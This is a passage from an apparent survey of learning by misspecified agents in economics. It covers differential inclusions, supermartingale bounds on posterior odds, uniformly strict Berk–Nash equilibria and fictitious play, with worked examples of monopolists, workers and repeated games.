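The last step is to allow mixes of these actions. Time in the equation runs like the logarithm of the period number, so at period 10,000 a hundredth of a unit of time covers about 100 periods. A learner close to indifference may switch many times in that stretch, and the shares then move in the average direction of its choices. The result is

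σ′ = r − σ,

where r may be any mix of actions, each of which is optimal under some belief held only on the models that best fit σ. A solution is a continuous path whose velocity has this form at almost every moment. Several solutions can start from the same point. The rest points are the generalized Berk–Nash equilibria, in which different actions may rest on different beliefs.

The derivation works for any rule for choosing actions that has the limit property just described, even if the learner does not maximise anything. The optimal policy of a learner who cares about the future is one such rule.

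Michel Benaïm, Josef Hofbauer and Sylvain Sorin extended the differential equation method to inclusions in 2005. Applied here, their work gives the theorem that Esponda and Pouzo stated in 2026. The theorem concerns the path that joins successive shares by straight lines. For any length of time T, with probability one, the path over the next T units of time gets arbitrarily close to some solution of the inclusion as the starting date grows. That solution must start near the current shares but need not start exactly at them.

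### One deadline for all starting points

As with ordinary differential equations, the path follows each solution only for a fixed time, so it may not converge to an equilibrium even if every solution does.

Suppose a point moves clockwise round a circle and slows to a stop at 12 o'clock. Every solution converges to 12 o'clock, but one that starts just past it has to make almost a full lap. The closer it starts, the longer this takes, because the motion near 12 o'clock is so slow. A path with small errors can reach 12 o'clock, slip past and go round again, and it can keep doing this forever.

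The definition of an attracting set excludes this. A set A is attracting if it has a neighbourhood U such that, for every distance ε, there is a single time T after which every solution that started in U is within ε of A. No such T exists on the circle. If U can be the whole space of action mixes, A is globally attracting, and the shares of the actions approach A with probability one.

The proof starts with any ε and the corresponding T. From any late enough date, the path stays within ε of some solution for T units of time. That solution is within ε of A by the end, wherever it started, so the path is then within 2ε of A. This holds from every late enough date, so the path is within 2ε of A at all later times.

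### The monopolist's share of high prices

Let s be the share of periods in which the monopolist with the wrong demand curves charges 10 rather than 2. It prefers 10 when s is below 1/36 and 2 when s is above 1/36, so the inclusion is

- s′ = 1 − s if s < 1/36
- s′ = −s if s > 1/36
- any velocity between −s and 1 − s if s = 1/36.

Solutions move towards 1/36 from both sides and stay once they arrive. Esponda and Pouzo show that they arrive within 35 units of time from any starting point, which is a loose bound but enough for the theorem. The slowest solution starts at s = 1 and shrinks like e^(−τ), so it takes ln 36, or about 3.6 units. In periods, this means that a firm that charged 10 in its first 100 periods would then charge 2 until about period 3,600. A firm that charged 2 in its first 3,500 periods would reach 1/36 after charging 10 for about 100 periods.

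So {1/36} is globally attracting, and the share converges to 1/36 with probability one. The firm's average revenue also converges, although the price never stops changing.

Suppose the noise in sales has variance 1 and, late in the process, the firm's estimate of the intercept is very close to 40. The firm then charges 10 whenever its estimate of the slope is below 10/3. In period t, charging 10 raises the slope estimate by about 7/t on average, because sales at 10 are lower than the firm expects, while charging 2 lowers it by only about 0.2/t. By this rough calculation, the firm charges 10 once and then 2 for about 35 periods, though the length of the gap varies a good deal.

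Economists can avoid the inclusion by adding small random payoff shocks that the learner sees before choosing an action. The probability of each action then varies smoothly with the belief, and an ordinary differential equation applies if each mix of actions has one best-fitting model. In 2016 Esponda and Pouzo used this approach to prove convergence for a monopolist who learns a single demand parameter. The shocks slightly raise the monopolist's equilibrium share of high prices, from 2.8% to 3.3% if the difference between the shocks to the two prices has a logistic distribution with a standard deviation of 1.8.

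### Why one unknown rules out cycles

The monopolist has only two actions, so its action shares lie on a line, where solutions can't cycle. The same is true for a learner with many actions if a single number indexes its models. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto assume that each mix of actions σ has one best-fitting model θ(σ) between 0 and 1. If the learner keeps taking an action, θ(σ) moves towards the model that fits that action best and never away from it. The direction of motion therefore depends only on the current θ. A cycle would require θ to pass the same value both rising and falling, so θ can't cycle.

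They conclude that if there are finitely many equilibrium beliefs, the learner's belief converges to one of them with probability one. This result applies to the learner with actions x0 and x1 whose belief ends up at 0 or 2/3.

The shares of the actions need not converge even when the belief does. If three or more actions are optimal at the limiting belief, many different mixes usually produce that belief, and the theorem does not determine the mix.

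### A learner who goes round in circles

With three actions and two unknowns, a cycle is possible. In an example from the same paper, the outcome is three numbers, y1, y2 and y3. Action x1 gives y1 a mean of 1 and the other two a mean of 0. Actions x2 and x3 do the same for y2 and y3. Each number has independent normal noise with variance 1. The learner knows that the three means are non-negative and add up to 1, but thinks that its action does not affect them. The best-fitting mean for each number is then the share of the time that the learner has taken the matching action.

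The paper specifies the learner's choice for each belief without giving payoffs. The following payoffs produce the same pattern of choices.

| Action | Payoff |
|---|---|
| x1 | y3 − 2 × y2 |
| x2 | y1 − 2 × y3 |
| x3 | y2 − 2 × y1 |

A learner who has mostly used x1 believes that y1 is high, and so prefers x2. Using x2 makes it believe that y2 is high and so prefer x3, and using x3 leads it back to x1.

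To see how long the learner stays with each action, let N1, N2 and N3 be the numbers of periods spent on x1, x2 and x3, and let each action's score be the learner's expected payoff from it multiplied by the total number of periods. Apart from noise, the scores are N3 − 2 × N2 for x1, N1 − 2 × N3 for x2 and N2 − 2 × N1 for x3. Suppose the learner has just switched from x3 to x1, so their scores are equal. Each period of x1 leaves the score of x1 unchanged, raises the score of x2 by 1 and lowers the score of x3 by 2. After L periods, x2 catches up with x1 and the learner switches to it. By then x3 is 2L behind. Each period of x2 raises the score of x3 by 1 and leaves that of x2 unchanged, so the learner stays with x2 for 2L periods.

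Every run is therefore twice as long as the one before. After many runs, the latest run takes up about half of all periods by the time it ends, the run before it about a quarter, and the one before that about an eighth. The three actions repeat in the same order, so the share of the action the learner is about to drop approaches 1/2 + 1/16 + 1/128 + … = 4/7, and the shares of the other two approach 2/7 and 1/7. If a run of x1 ends at period 1,000, the shares develop as follows.

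| End of run | Action in the run | Share of x1 | Share of x2 | Share of x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | x1 | 4/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 |
| 2,000 | x2 | 2/7 | 4/7 | 1/7 |
| 4,000 | x3 | 1/7 | 2/7 | 4/7 |
| 8,000 | x1 | 4/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 |

Each lap takes eight times as many periods as the one before. The average of y1 swings between 1/7 and 4/7 forever, so it has no limit.

The learner is confident at every stage. At period 1,000 it estimates the mean of y1 at about 0.57, and its belief about that mean has a standard deviation of about 0.026. A thousand periods later its estimate is 0.29, about eleven of those standard deviations lower. Its earnings give no sign of a problem, because every action earns 0 on average and, along the cycle, the learner always expects about 0 from the action it is taking.

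### The centre of the cycle

The example has one equilibrium, where each action has a share of 1/3 and all three look equally good. Since runs double in length, a solution that starts near this equilibrium spirals outwards. However close it starts, it gets about halfway to the cycle in the time the number of periods takes to double. One solution that starts exactly at the equilibrium stays there forever, while others leave it.

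In 2019 Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto called such an equilibrium repelling and stated that the action shares converge to it with probability zero. Their version of the main theorem compared the path with a solution that starts exactly at the current shares. A path near the equilibrium, but not at it, would then have to follow a solution that moves away from it.

*A Note on Asymptotic Pseudo Trajectories for Set-Valued Dynamics* (Benaim, Hofbauer and Sorin, 2022) corrects a definition in their 2005 paper after Scholom Schechtman pointed out an inaccuracy. For ordinary differential equations with bounded slopes, it does not matter whether the comparison solution starts at the current point or only near it, because two solutions that start close together stay close for any fixed time. For differential inclusions, requiring the comparison solution to start at the current point is a strictly stronger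 condition than requiring it to start nearby.

The self-reinforcing learner with two actions shows why. If its share of x1 is slightly above 1/2, the only solution from that point rises towards 1 and passes 0.8 within one unit of time. But a solution that starts at exactly 1/2 can stay there. A path that stayed just above 1/2 would be close to this constant solution for any length of time, even though every solution that starts from a point on the path rises towards 1.

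Esponda and Pouzo use the weaker requirement in their 2026 chapter. They explain that under this requirement the theorem cannot rule out convergence to an unstable equilibrium, because the comparison solution may start at the equilibrium and stay there. Their chapter is the safer reference because it came after the 2022 note and the corrigendum that Esponda and colleagues published that year.

In the three-action example, the weaker theorem still implies that the shares either converge to the centre or follow the cycle. If the path of shares does not converge to the centre, it is at least some fixed distance away at arbitrarily late dates. From such a date, it follows a solution that also starts away from the centre and reaches the neighbourhood of the cycle within a fixed time. The path then stays in that neighbourhood.

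The doubling of the runs, together with the noise, can rule out convergence to the centre. Suppose that at a switch two actions have equal scores and the third is G behind. The next run lasts about G periods, plus or minus about 3.7 × √G. That is 1,000 ± 120 for a gap of 1,000, and 1,000,000 ± 4,000 for a gap of a million. The relative error shrinks as the gaps grow, so from a large enough gap, with high probability, every later run is at least 1.5 times as long as the one before. Each run then makes up about a third or more of all periods so far when it ends, so the shares cannot converge. If the gap is small, there is at least some fixed positive probability that the noise makes it large enough within a fixed number of periods. At every date, then, the probability of never converging to the centre is above some fixed positive number. By Pemantle's argument for unstable points, convergence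 to the centre has probability zero.

Pemantle's theorem does not apply directly, because it needs noise in the recursion itself, and the recursion for the shares has none. Murooka and Yamamoto (2025), in *Bayesian Learning When Players Are Misspecified about Others*, extended the theorem to processes with normally distributed noise, which most applications assume and earlier versions did not cover in general. They prove that a process has zero probability of converging to a linearly unstable steady state, meaning one where the linear approximation of the motion pushes the process away. The velocity jumps at the centre of the cycle, so the motion has no linear approximation there.

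### Several attracting sets and many actions

When an inclusion has several attracting sets, which one the learner approaches depends on the prior and early luck. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto prove that for some prior that rules out no model, the learner approaches a given attracting set with positive probability, provided the set is robustly attracting, which not all attracting sets are. Roughly, solutions that start near the set must stay in its basin even if, at each moment, the learner may respond to shares slightly different from the actual ones. This matters because a real learner's belief only approximately matches the shares. An action is robustly attracting if it is the only optimal choice for all shares close to those from always taking it.

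The method gets harder to use as the number of actions grows, because the inclusion has one dimension fewer than there are actions. The inclusion can sometimes be rewritten in terms of the models, which helps more when one parameter indexes them than when several do. In 2023 Murooka and Yamamoto extended the approach to a continuum of actions.

Sometimes we can narrow down the learner's long-run actions without solving the inclusion. In 2025 Esponda and Pouzo proposed eliminating actions in rounds, starting from the full set. Each round keeps only the actions that are optimal under some belief over the models that best fit the data generated by some mix of the remaining actions. The process stops when a round eliminates nothing. With probability one, every action that the learner takes infinitely often survives.

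For example, suppose the overconfident worker, whose best effort equals the believed return, can choose only efforts of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. Constant effort x leads to a believed return of (1 + x)/(2 + x), and a mix of efforts leads to a weighted average of these values.

| Round | Efforts still possible | Believed returns they can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 to 1 | 0.500 to 0.667 |
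| 1 | 0.50 to 0.67 | 0.600 to 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.615 to 0.620 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.618 |

After three rounds of elimination only 0.62 is left, so the worker's effort settles there with probability one under any prior that rules out none of these returns. Elimination removes no actions for the monopolist or the learner with three actions, because each action is the best response to a belief that some mix of the others produces. Only the differential inclusion shows that the monopolist's action shares converge and the other learner's do not.

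## Supermartingales and concentration bounds

The differential methods track quantities whose steps shrink over time, such as a mean belief or the shares of past actions. Steps in the odds between two models do not shrink in this way. Other tools track the posterior itself by adapting the martingales and exponential bounds of passive learning to data that depend on the learner's actions.

### Odds raised to a power

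Suppose first that θ is the true model and θ′ is a rival. Observing outcome y after action x multiplies the odds of θ′ against θ by q_θ′(y | x)/q(y | x). The expected value of this factor is Σ_y q_θ′(y | x) = 1. So the odds of any rival against the true model are a martingale under the true process, whatever the learner does.

This fails if neither model is true. Suppose a coin is fair, but one model puts the probability of heads at 0.3 and the other at 0.6. The 0.6 model fits better, so the odds of the 0.3 model against it tend to zero. But each head multiplies those odds by 0.5 and each tail multiplies them by 1.75, so the expected odds grow by 12.5% per flip. This growth comes from a few very unlikely runs of tails in which the odds become enormous.

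Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2021), in *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning*, restored the argument by raising the odds to a small power, which shrinks those extreme values. Let R_t be the odds μ_t(θ′)/μ_t(θ), let λ be a positive number, and let x be the next action. Then

E[R_{t+1}^λ | past] = R_t^λ × Σ q(y | x) × [q_θ′(y | x)/q_θ(y | x)]^λ, summed over the outcomes y.

If the sum is at most 1, R_t^λ is a supermartingale, meaning its expected next value is never above its current value. This holds even if the learner used the whole past to choose x, because x is already fixed when the outcome arrives. The argument does not require independent data or a convergent average.

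For the coin, the expected factor depends on the power as follows.

| Power λ | Expected factor per flip |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.125 |
| 1/2 | 1.015 |
| 1/3 | 0.9994 |

If θ fits strictly better than θ′ under action x, the sum is below 1 for any small enough power λ > 0, provided extreme likelihood ratios are not too common. This is because the sum equals 1 at λ = 0, and its slope there is the expected log-likelihood ratio K(θ, x) − K(θ′, x), which is negative. The condition on likelihood ratios holds for normal noise, and for finitely many outcomes when each has positive probability under every model.

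A non-negative supermartingale converges with probability one, and the probability that it ever reaches C times its starting value is at most 1/C. If the odds of 0.3 against 0.6 start at 1 to 1,000, their cube root starts at 0.1 and must grow tenfold for the odds to become even, so the probability that this ever happens is at most 10%.

The log odds are also a supermartingale when θ fits better, but they have no lower bound, so neither property applies to them. The odds raised to a power stay above zero.

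### When beliefs near certainty stay there

When actions depend on beliefs, a model may fit better than its rivals at some beliefs and worse at others. Frick and colleagues therefore apply the supermartingale only in a region around certainty in one model, and stop if the belief leaves that region. Their main theorem, which has two parts, assumes finitely many models and data that vary continuously with the belief near certainty.

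- Certainty in θ is locally stable if there is one power λ for which the expected factor is below 1 against every rival, at all beliefs near certainty in θ. The closer the belief starts to certainty, the closer to 1 is the probability that it converges there.
- Certainty in θ is unstable if some rival has this advantage over θ at all nearby beliefs. The belief then leaves the neighbourhood with probability one.

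The proof of the first part uses the bound on large values to show that the belief probably never leaves the region. If it stays, the odds of each rival converge. The limit must be zero, because some outcomes keep multiplying the odds by a factor other than 1, which would prevent them from converging to a positive number.

Certainty in a model is locally stable if that model is the unique best fit for the data that certainty in it would produce. The second part applies to the firm that considers only Φ = 2 and Φ = 4, because near-certainty in either value leads to a price at which the other fits better.

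### Eliminating models and actions

Local stability does not guarantee that a learner who starts farther away will ever reach the stable belief. To get a global result, Frick and colleagues eliminate models in rounds. Each round removes a model if another remaining model fits better at every belief over the remaining models. If choices vary continuously with beliefs, the learner's belief concentrates on the surviving models with probability one.

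Suppose a firm's average demand at price a is 6 − 2a, but the firm thinks it is Φ − a, with Φ between 0 and 8. If its mean belief about Φ is x, it charges x/2 and sees average demand of 6 − x, so the best-fitting Φ is 6 − x/2. When x is between 0 and 8, the best-fitting Φ is therefore between 2 and 6. Beliefs in that range lead to values between 3 and 5, then between 3.5 and 4.5, and the range keeps shrinking towards 4. The firm's price converges to 2 and its average revenue to 4, although a price of 1.5 would earn 4.5.

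Heidhues and colleagues use a differential equation to prove convergence when signals are normally distributed, or in a few similar cases. Elimination works here for any noise with a log-concave density that is positive everywhere, provided the firm knows that density. But it fails in their example, where true demand is 6 − 3a and the best-fitting Φ is therefore 6 − x. Beliefs between 0 and 6 produce data that fit values between 0 and 6, so elimination never narrows this range, although the firm's belief converges to 3.

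The elimination of actions that determined the overconfident worker's effort has the same structure. In *Berk-Nash Rationalizability*, Esponda and Pouzo (2025) call the surviving actions rationalizable and prove that they include even those that the learner only approaches infinitely often. Eliminating actions, unlike eliminating models, does not require choices to vary continuously with beliefs, so it covers learners with finitely many actions.

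### Learning that slows down

Comparing models only where the learner is certain is not enough when the learner stops seeking information as it becomes sure. Frick and colleagues study a person who learns about their own ability by putting effort into getting informative feedback. The probability of good feedback is a base rate plus effort times ability.

Suppose the person's true ability is 0.2, but they also consider 0.4 possible. The true base rate is 0.3, but they are sure it is 0.2. They therefore credit their ability with some good feedback that they would have received anyway.

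| Effort | True probability of good feedback | Predicted if ability is 0.2 (true) | Predicted if ability is 0.4 (false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Under the true ability, the predicted probability of good feedback is always 0.1 too low. The false ability offsets part of the mistake about the base rate, and all of it at an effort of 0.5. At an effort of 0.25, good feedback multiplies the odds of the true ability against the false one by 0.25/0.30, and bad feedback by 0.75/0.70. Since good feedback comes 35% of the time, the expected factor is 0.988.

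As the person becomes more certain, they have less reason to exert effort to get feedback, and they have none once they are certain. The two models make the same predictions at zero effort, so certainty in either ability is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. At every effort above zero and up to 0.5, the false ability fits at least as well as the true one. If effort never exceeds 0.5, the odds of the true ability are a supermartingale at every belief. If the person also exerts some effort whenever they are unsure, these odds tend to zero and the person becomes certain of the false ability, 0.4.

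The theorem covers this case because its conditions apply to beliefs near certainty but not to certainty itself. Esponda and Pouzo use the example to show why KL divergence is too coarse. If one model fits better at every nearby belief but its advantage vanishes at certainty, the power needed for the supermartingale may shrink towards zero, so no single power works throughout the neighbourhood. Frick and colleagues constructed a case of this kind in which certainty in the better-fitting model is unstable.

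### Why a tiny error can ruin learning

If the person knows the base rate, the true ability fits best at every positive effort. They then learn the truth with probability one, as long as the cost of small amounts of feedback is low enough that they keep seeking some. A cost equal to effort cubed is low enough, for example, if the value of information meets a smoothness condition.

Now suppose they think the base rate is 0.29 instead of 0.30. If feedback is free, they always get as much as possible. At an effort of 0.5, the true probability of good feedback is 0.40, and the predictions are 0.39 for the true ability and 0.49 for the false one. The odds in favour of the true ability over the false one grow by a factor of about 10 million in 1,000 periods.

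If getting feedback takes effort, the person puts in less as they become surer of the true ability. Once effort falls below about 0.1, the false ability fits the data better and the odds shift towards it, so the person can never become certain of the truth. Effort also falls below 0.1 when they are nearly certain of the false ability, but there the data support their belief, and in the long run they become certain of it.

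Frick and colleagues prove this for any finite list of possible abilities and any error in the base rate, however small. If the person underestimates the base rate, they become certain of the highest ability on the list, whatever their true ability is. If they overestimate it, they become certain of the lowest. The usual intuition that small errors do little harm depends on the true model's advantage in fit staying above some fixed amount. As learning slows, that advantage shrinks to zero, and any fixed error eventually exceeds it.

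Beliefs may take a very long time to approach their limit. With an error of 0.01, the false ability's advantage is at most about 0.00024 per period, so it takes more than 4,000 periods to change the odds by a factor of e. With an error of 0.001, it takes more than 400,000. The person must also first be lucky enough to get through the intermediate beliefs, where they buy more feedback and the true ability fits better. Someone with a small error could therefore spend nearly all their life close to the truth.

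A little free information also protects the learner. If the person with an error of 0.01 always receives feedback worth an effort of 0.15, in addition to whatever they acquire themselves, the true ability fits better at every belief, and they learn it. Frick and colleagues show that the less free information there is, the smaller the error that can prevent learning.

Their theorems describe beliefs near certainty in one model. They do not cover beliefs that settle while still divided between models, such as those of the seller stuck at an uninformative price. Frick and colleagues suggest that a different function of the posterior odds could serve as the supermartingale in such cases, but leave the problem open.

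### Bounds that hold on every sequence of outcomes

A supermartingale argument still uses the true probabilities. In their 2023 paper on pathwise concentration, Fudenberg and colleagues bound beliefs without using those probabilities. With finitely many models, a simple version of their bound follows from Bayes' rule.

Suppose the learner thinks its actions don't affect outcomes. After t outcomes, let θ* be the model that best fits the observed shares of each outcome. If another model's average log-likelihood is lower by more than ε, its posterior odds relative to θ* are at most its prior odds times exp(−εt). With four models of equal prior probability, at most three fit that badly, and their combined posterior probability is at most 3 × exp(−εt). For ε = 0.05 and t = 200, the bound is about 0.014%.

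This holds on every sequence of 200 outcomes, because the argument doesn't depend on how the outcomes arose. They could be independent, result from the learner's own choices, or come from an opponent who wants to mislead the learner.

Fudenberg and colleagues extend the bound to infinitely many models when there are finitely many outcomes. For every ε and every α below 1, there is a positive constant A such that, at every date and on every sequence,

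(posterior odds in favour of models within ε of the best fit) ≥ A × exp(αεt).

The prior must give each neighbourhood of each model the learner considers at least some positive minimum probability, which may depend on the neighbourhood's size but not on the model. The prior can rule out the truth. A 1990 theorem by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman did not cover misspecified learners because it required a prior that ruled out no distribution.

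In the earlier example, a person keeps doubling the time they spend on each of two actions, so the average outcome swings between about 0.42 and 0.58 forever. If they start with a uniform prior and think their actions don't affect outcomes, the bound shows that their belief is concentrated near the current average at every late date, whatever the sequence of outcomes. Their belief therefore swings with the average.

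The bound does not show where the observed shares go, which depends on how the learner acts. Finding that out requires one of the other methods.

The bound also allows the posterior to stay divided between models whose difference in fit tends to zero, as happens with the self-correcting learner who considers only 1/4 and 3/4.

When there are infinitely many possible outcomes, there may be no bound that holds on every sequence. Suppose a learner has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1 for the mean of observations that have variance 1. If the first 100 observations average 1,000, the posterior mean is about 990 and the posterior standard deviation is about 0.1, so the posterior mean is about a hundred standard deviations below the value that best fits the data. Larger averages would produce larger gaps, so no fixed number of observations guarantees a posterior close to the best-fitting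 value on every sequence. Restricting the possible means to a bounded range avoids this problem.

The result also supports anticipated utility, a common shortcut in macroeconomics in which people act as if their current best estimate were certain to be correct. Fudenberg and colleagues consider problems with one unknown parameter, where actions affect payoffs but not outcomes. Under conditions on how sharply the likelihood peaks, for any chosen margin there is a number of periods after which the shortcut's action and a Bayesian's optimal action differ by less than that margin, and the same number works for every sequence that meets the conditions.

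### Which actions can become permanent

In 2021, Fudenberg and colleagues connected theorems about beliefs, like those above, to equilibrium refinements such as uniform strictness, which describe actions. Their work covers learners with finitely many actions and outcomes. They call an action uniformly stable if, under every optimal policy and for every probability below 1, the learner settles on the action with at least that probability from every prior concentrated enough on models that nearly match the action's best-fitting predictions. They proved that an action is uniformly stable exactly when it is a uniformly strict Berk–Nash equilibrium.

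Suppose an action is the only optimal one under every belief over its best-fitting models. It is then better than the alternatives by some fixed margin at all nearby beliefs. A patient learner might also value the information from other actions, but that value is smaller than the margin when beliefs are concentrated enough. While the learner repeats the action, a power of the odds against the best-fitting models is a supermartingale, as in Frick and colleagues' work. If the odds start low enough, then with high probability they never grow enough to change the learner's choice.

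For the other direction, suppose some belief over the best-fitting models makes another action at least as good. Then the learner is willing to take that action under some best-fitting model. A learner that starts out certain of this model can take the action forever, since nothing it sees changes its belief.

Suppose the seller who overlooks its competitor's response to its output considers only two probabilities that the competitor produces 2. These are 1/3, which is true after a high output, and 2/3, which is true after a low output. The seller's initial odds of 1/3 against 2/3 are 1 to 8, and it prefers low output until the odds are even. While the seller produces low output, the competitor produces 2 with probability 2/3, which halves the odds, and 1 with probability 1/3, which doubles them. The odds are therefore a martingale, and the probability that they ever become even is exactly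 1/8. If they start at 1 to 1,024, the probability is below 0.1%.

Stability concerns priors near the equilibrium. Fudenberg and colleagues call an action positively attractive if the learner has some chance of settling on it from every prior that rules out none of the learner's models. They prove that uniformly strict equilibria have this property if the learner thinks that its actions don't affect outcomes. Every outcome is possible under every action, so any action can produce a run of outcomes that looks like data from the equilibrium action. By the concentration bound, a long enough run brings beliefs close to the equilibrium action's best-fitting models, where the stability result applies.

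The chance of settling on low output may be tiny. If the seller starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of 1/3, it produces high output, and the odds become even with probability 1/1,024. If it tosses a coin whenever it is indifferent, it settles on low output with probability about 0.05%.

If the learner knows its actions matter, a uniformly strict equilibrium may be unreachable. In another of the paper's examples, a central bank chooses between a floating exchange rate and a peg to the dollar. It gains 1 from a boom under floating and 1.5 under the peg, but loses 1 if speculators attack the peg. It knows a peg raises the probability of a boom by a third, from a baseline that it thinks is either 1/3 or 2/3. It also thinks the probability that speculators attack a peg is either 10%, the true value, or 90%.

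A bank that pegged for a long time would learn that attacks are rare. Pegging would then be worth at least 0.9 and floating at most 0.67, so the peg is a uniformly strict equilibrium. But a bank that is nearly certain of the 90% figure expects between 0.1 and 0.6 from the peg, and more from floating in either case. It therefore floats and learns nothing about attacks on a peg. However patient the bank is, a strong enough prior will keep it floating forever.

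Patience does help when the learner thinks that one action's results reveal nothing about the other actions. In such bandit problems, an equilibrium is positively attractive for every sufficiently patient learner if the chosen action is strictly best under some best-fitting belief and all best-fitting models agree about that action's outcomes. A patient learner tries each alternative that might be better, and always has some chance of seeing disappointing results from all of them.

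But even a very patient misspecified learner can abandon the best option. Suppose a machine pays 1 half the time, a safe alternative always pays 0.4, and the learner thinks the machine pays with probability either 0.25 or 0.75. The two hypotheses fit the payoffs equally well on average, as they did for the fair coin, so with probability one the learner eventually becomes confident enough in 0.25 to switch to the alternative for good. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that this happens at every discount factor below 1. For a correctly specified learner, the probability of such a mistake tends to zero as the learner becomes more patient.

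Their third condition covers problems in which actions, outcomes and models can all be ranked, and better outcomes favour both higher actions and higher-ranked models. If the highest or lowest action is a strict equilibrium that passes the uniformity test, it is positively attractive. In their example, a worker chooses an effort of 0, 1 or 2 and earns effort × success − effort/2, where success is 1 or 0. The true probabilities of success at the three efforts are 1/12, 1/2 and 9/10. The worker thinks they are 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, plus a skill term between −1/4 and 1/4.

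At an effort of 0, the worker succeeds one time in twelve, which exactly matches a skill of −1/4. A worker who believes their skill is −1/4 expects to lose money on average at efforts of 1 and 2, and so stays at 0. At an effort of 2, the worker infers a high skill and earns 0.8 per period on average. The worker has some chance of ending up in either situation as long as the prior doesn't rule out any skill level in the range.

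### What each method assumes and delivers

In their survey chapter, Esponda and Pouzo regard the methods that follow actions, action shares and beliefs as complementary, and expect applied work to often combine or adapt them. The table also includes the ordinary differential equation method, the concentration bounds and the two kinds of elimination.

| Method | Main assumptions | What it delivers | What it leaves open |
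|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary differential equation | A few numbers summarise the belief and move in steps of about 1/t | Convergence to stable rest points, and its speed | Beliefs whose steps do not shrink |
| Differential inclusion | Finitely many actions; usually a learner who considers only the current payoff | Long-run shares of actions, including cycles | Convergence to unstable equilibria; hard to solve with many actions |
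| Supermartingale of the odds | Usually finitely many models; choices that vary continuously with beliefs near certainty | Whether beliefs near certainty stay there, even when learning slows down | Beliefs that stay divided between models |
| Bounds on every sequence | Finitely many outcomes; a prior that is not too thin near any model | How fast beliefs come to match the observed data | Which data the learner will produce |
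| Uniform strictness | Finitely many actions and outcomes; any discount factor below 1 | Which actions can become permanent | Long-run behaviour when no action becomes permanent |
| Elimination of models | Choices that vary continuously with all beliefs | A set of models on which beliefs concentrate | Which survivors the learner ends up believing |
| Elimination of actions | Best responses to best-fitting beliefs; no continuity of choices | A set that contains every action taken infinitely often | How often the learner takes each survivor |

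## Several learners who respond to one another

In most of the problems so far, each action had a fixed distribution of outcomes, even while the learner kept changing its action. In a game, the outcome also depends on the other players' actions, and they are learning too. Suppose two players meet repeatedly, and each assumes that the other draws its actions from one fixed distribution. But each adjusts its own play as it learns, so neither draws from a fixed distribution. Both players have a false model for as long as either is still learning.

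The martingale law of large numbers still applies, so the share of periods in which an opponent takes an action approaches the average probability with which the opponent chose it. But a player wants to predict the opponent's next action, and an average of past probabilities can be a poor guide to that.

### Fictitious play

In 1951 George Brown proposed a learning rule called fictitious play, in which each player chooses a best reply to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, notes that a Bayesian follows this rule if they care only about the current period and their prior includes only memoryless strategies, such as "play left with probability p, whatever has happened so far". But fictitious play is not memoryless, because it depends on the opponent's past actions, so each player rules out the kind of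 strategy that it uses itself.

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player A wins 1 from player B if the coins match, and B wins 1 from A if they differ. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose heads with probability 1/2. Under fictitious play, A shows the side B has shown more often so far, and B shows the side A has shown less often. If both start with heads, the next pair of choices lasts 2 periods, and the pairs after that last 4, 6, 8 and so on. After t periods, these runs are about 2√t long, which is small compared with t, so each player's share of heads converges to 1/2. Each player's belief about the probability that the other will show heads next also converges to 1/2, although the choices are never random. After 10,000 periods, each player shows the same side for hundreds of periods at a time, while the other still believes that heads and tails are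 about equally likely.

*On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play* (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2002) lists the games in which beliefs are known to converge to a Nash equilibrium. They include two-player zero-sum games, such as matching pennies, and two-player games with two actions each. But convergence can be extremely slow. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error in zero-sum games shrinks like 1/√t, where t is the number of periods. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) shows that with n actions it can shrink as slowly as t^(−1/n) if ties are broken unfavourably. With ten actions, halving the error could then take about 1,000 times as many periods.

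Convergence of beliefs also doesn't guarantee that the players do well. Suppose Ann and Bob each earn 1 if they go to the same café and 0 otherwise. At first, Ann slightly expects Bob at the east café and Bob slightly expects Ann at the west one. Each gives this initial belief the weight of half an observation. On the first day, Ann goes east and Bob goes west. Ann has now seen Bob in the west, which outweighs her initial belief, so she goes west the next day. Bob goes east for the same reason. On the third day they swap back, and they keep swapping forever, so they never meet even though their beliefs converge.

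Both players go to each café half the time, and each comes to believe that the other chooses at random. These beliefs match a Nash equilibrium in which they would meet on half of the days on average, but they never meet. A record of each day's choices by both players would show the pattern, but fictitious play uses only the opponent's totals, so neither player notices.

### Shapley's cycle

*Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (Shapley, 1964) presented a class of games in which even the beliefs fail to converge. *Fictitious play in 3x3 games* (van Strien and Sparrow, 2011) describes the idea as player A wanting to copy player B, while B wants to be one action ahead of A. Let the actions be 1, 2 and 3, with 1 following 3, and let a player earn 1 when it gets what it wants and 0 otherwise. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action with probability 1/3, which earns each an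 average of 1/3 per period.

Suppose both start with action 1 and keep their current action when they are indifferent. Fictitious play then goes as follows.

| Periods | A's action | B's action | Who earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | A |
| 2–3 | 1 | 2 | B |
| 4–7 | 2 | 2 | A |
| 8–14 | 2 | 3 | B |
| 15–26 | 3 | 3 | A |
| 27–45 | 3 | 1 | B |
| 46–74 | 1 | 1 | A |

From the fifth run on, the length of each run is 3 more than the sum of the lengths of the run before it and the run three before it. The ratio of successive run lengths therefore approaches 1.47, the solution of λ³ = λ² + 1, and each lap of six runs eventually takes about ten times as many periods as the lap before. The runs grow in proportion to the total number of periods, whereas in matching pennies they became short compared with it. The share of each action swings between about 13% and 59% forever, much like the shares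 of the single learner who cycled through three actions.

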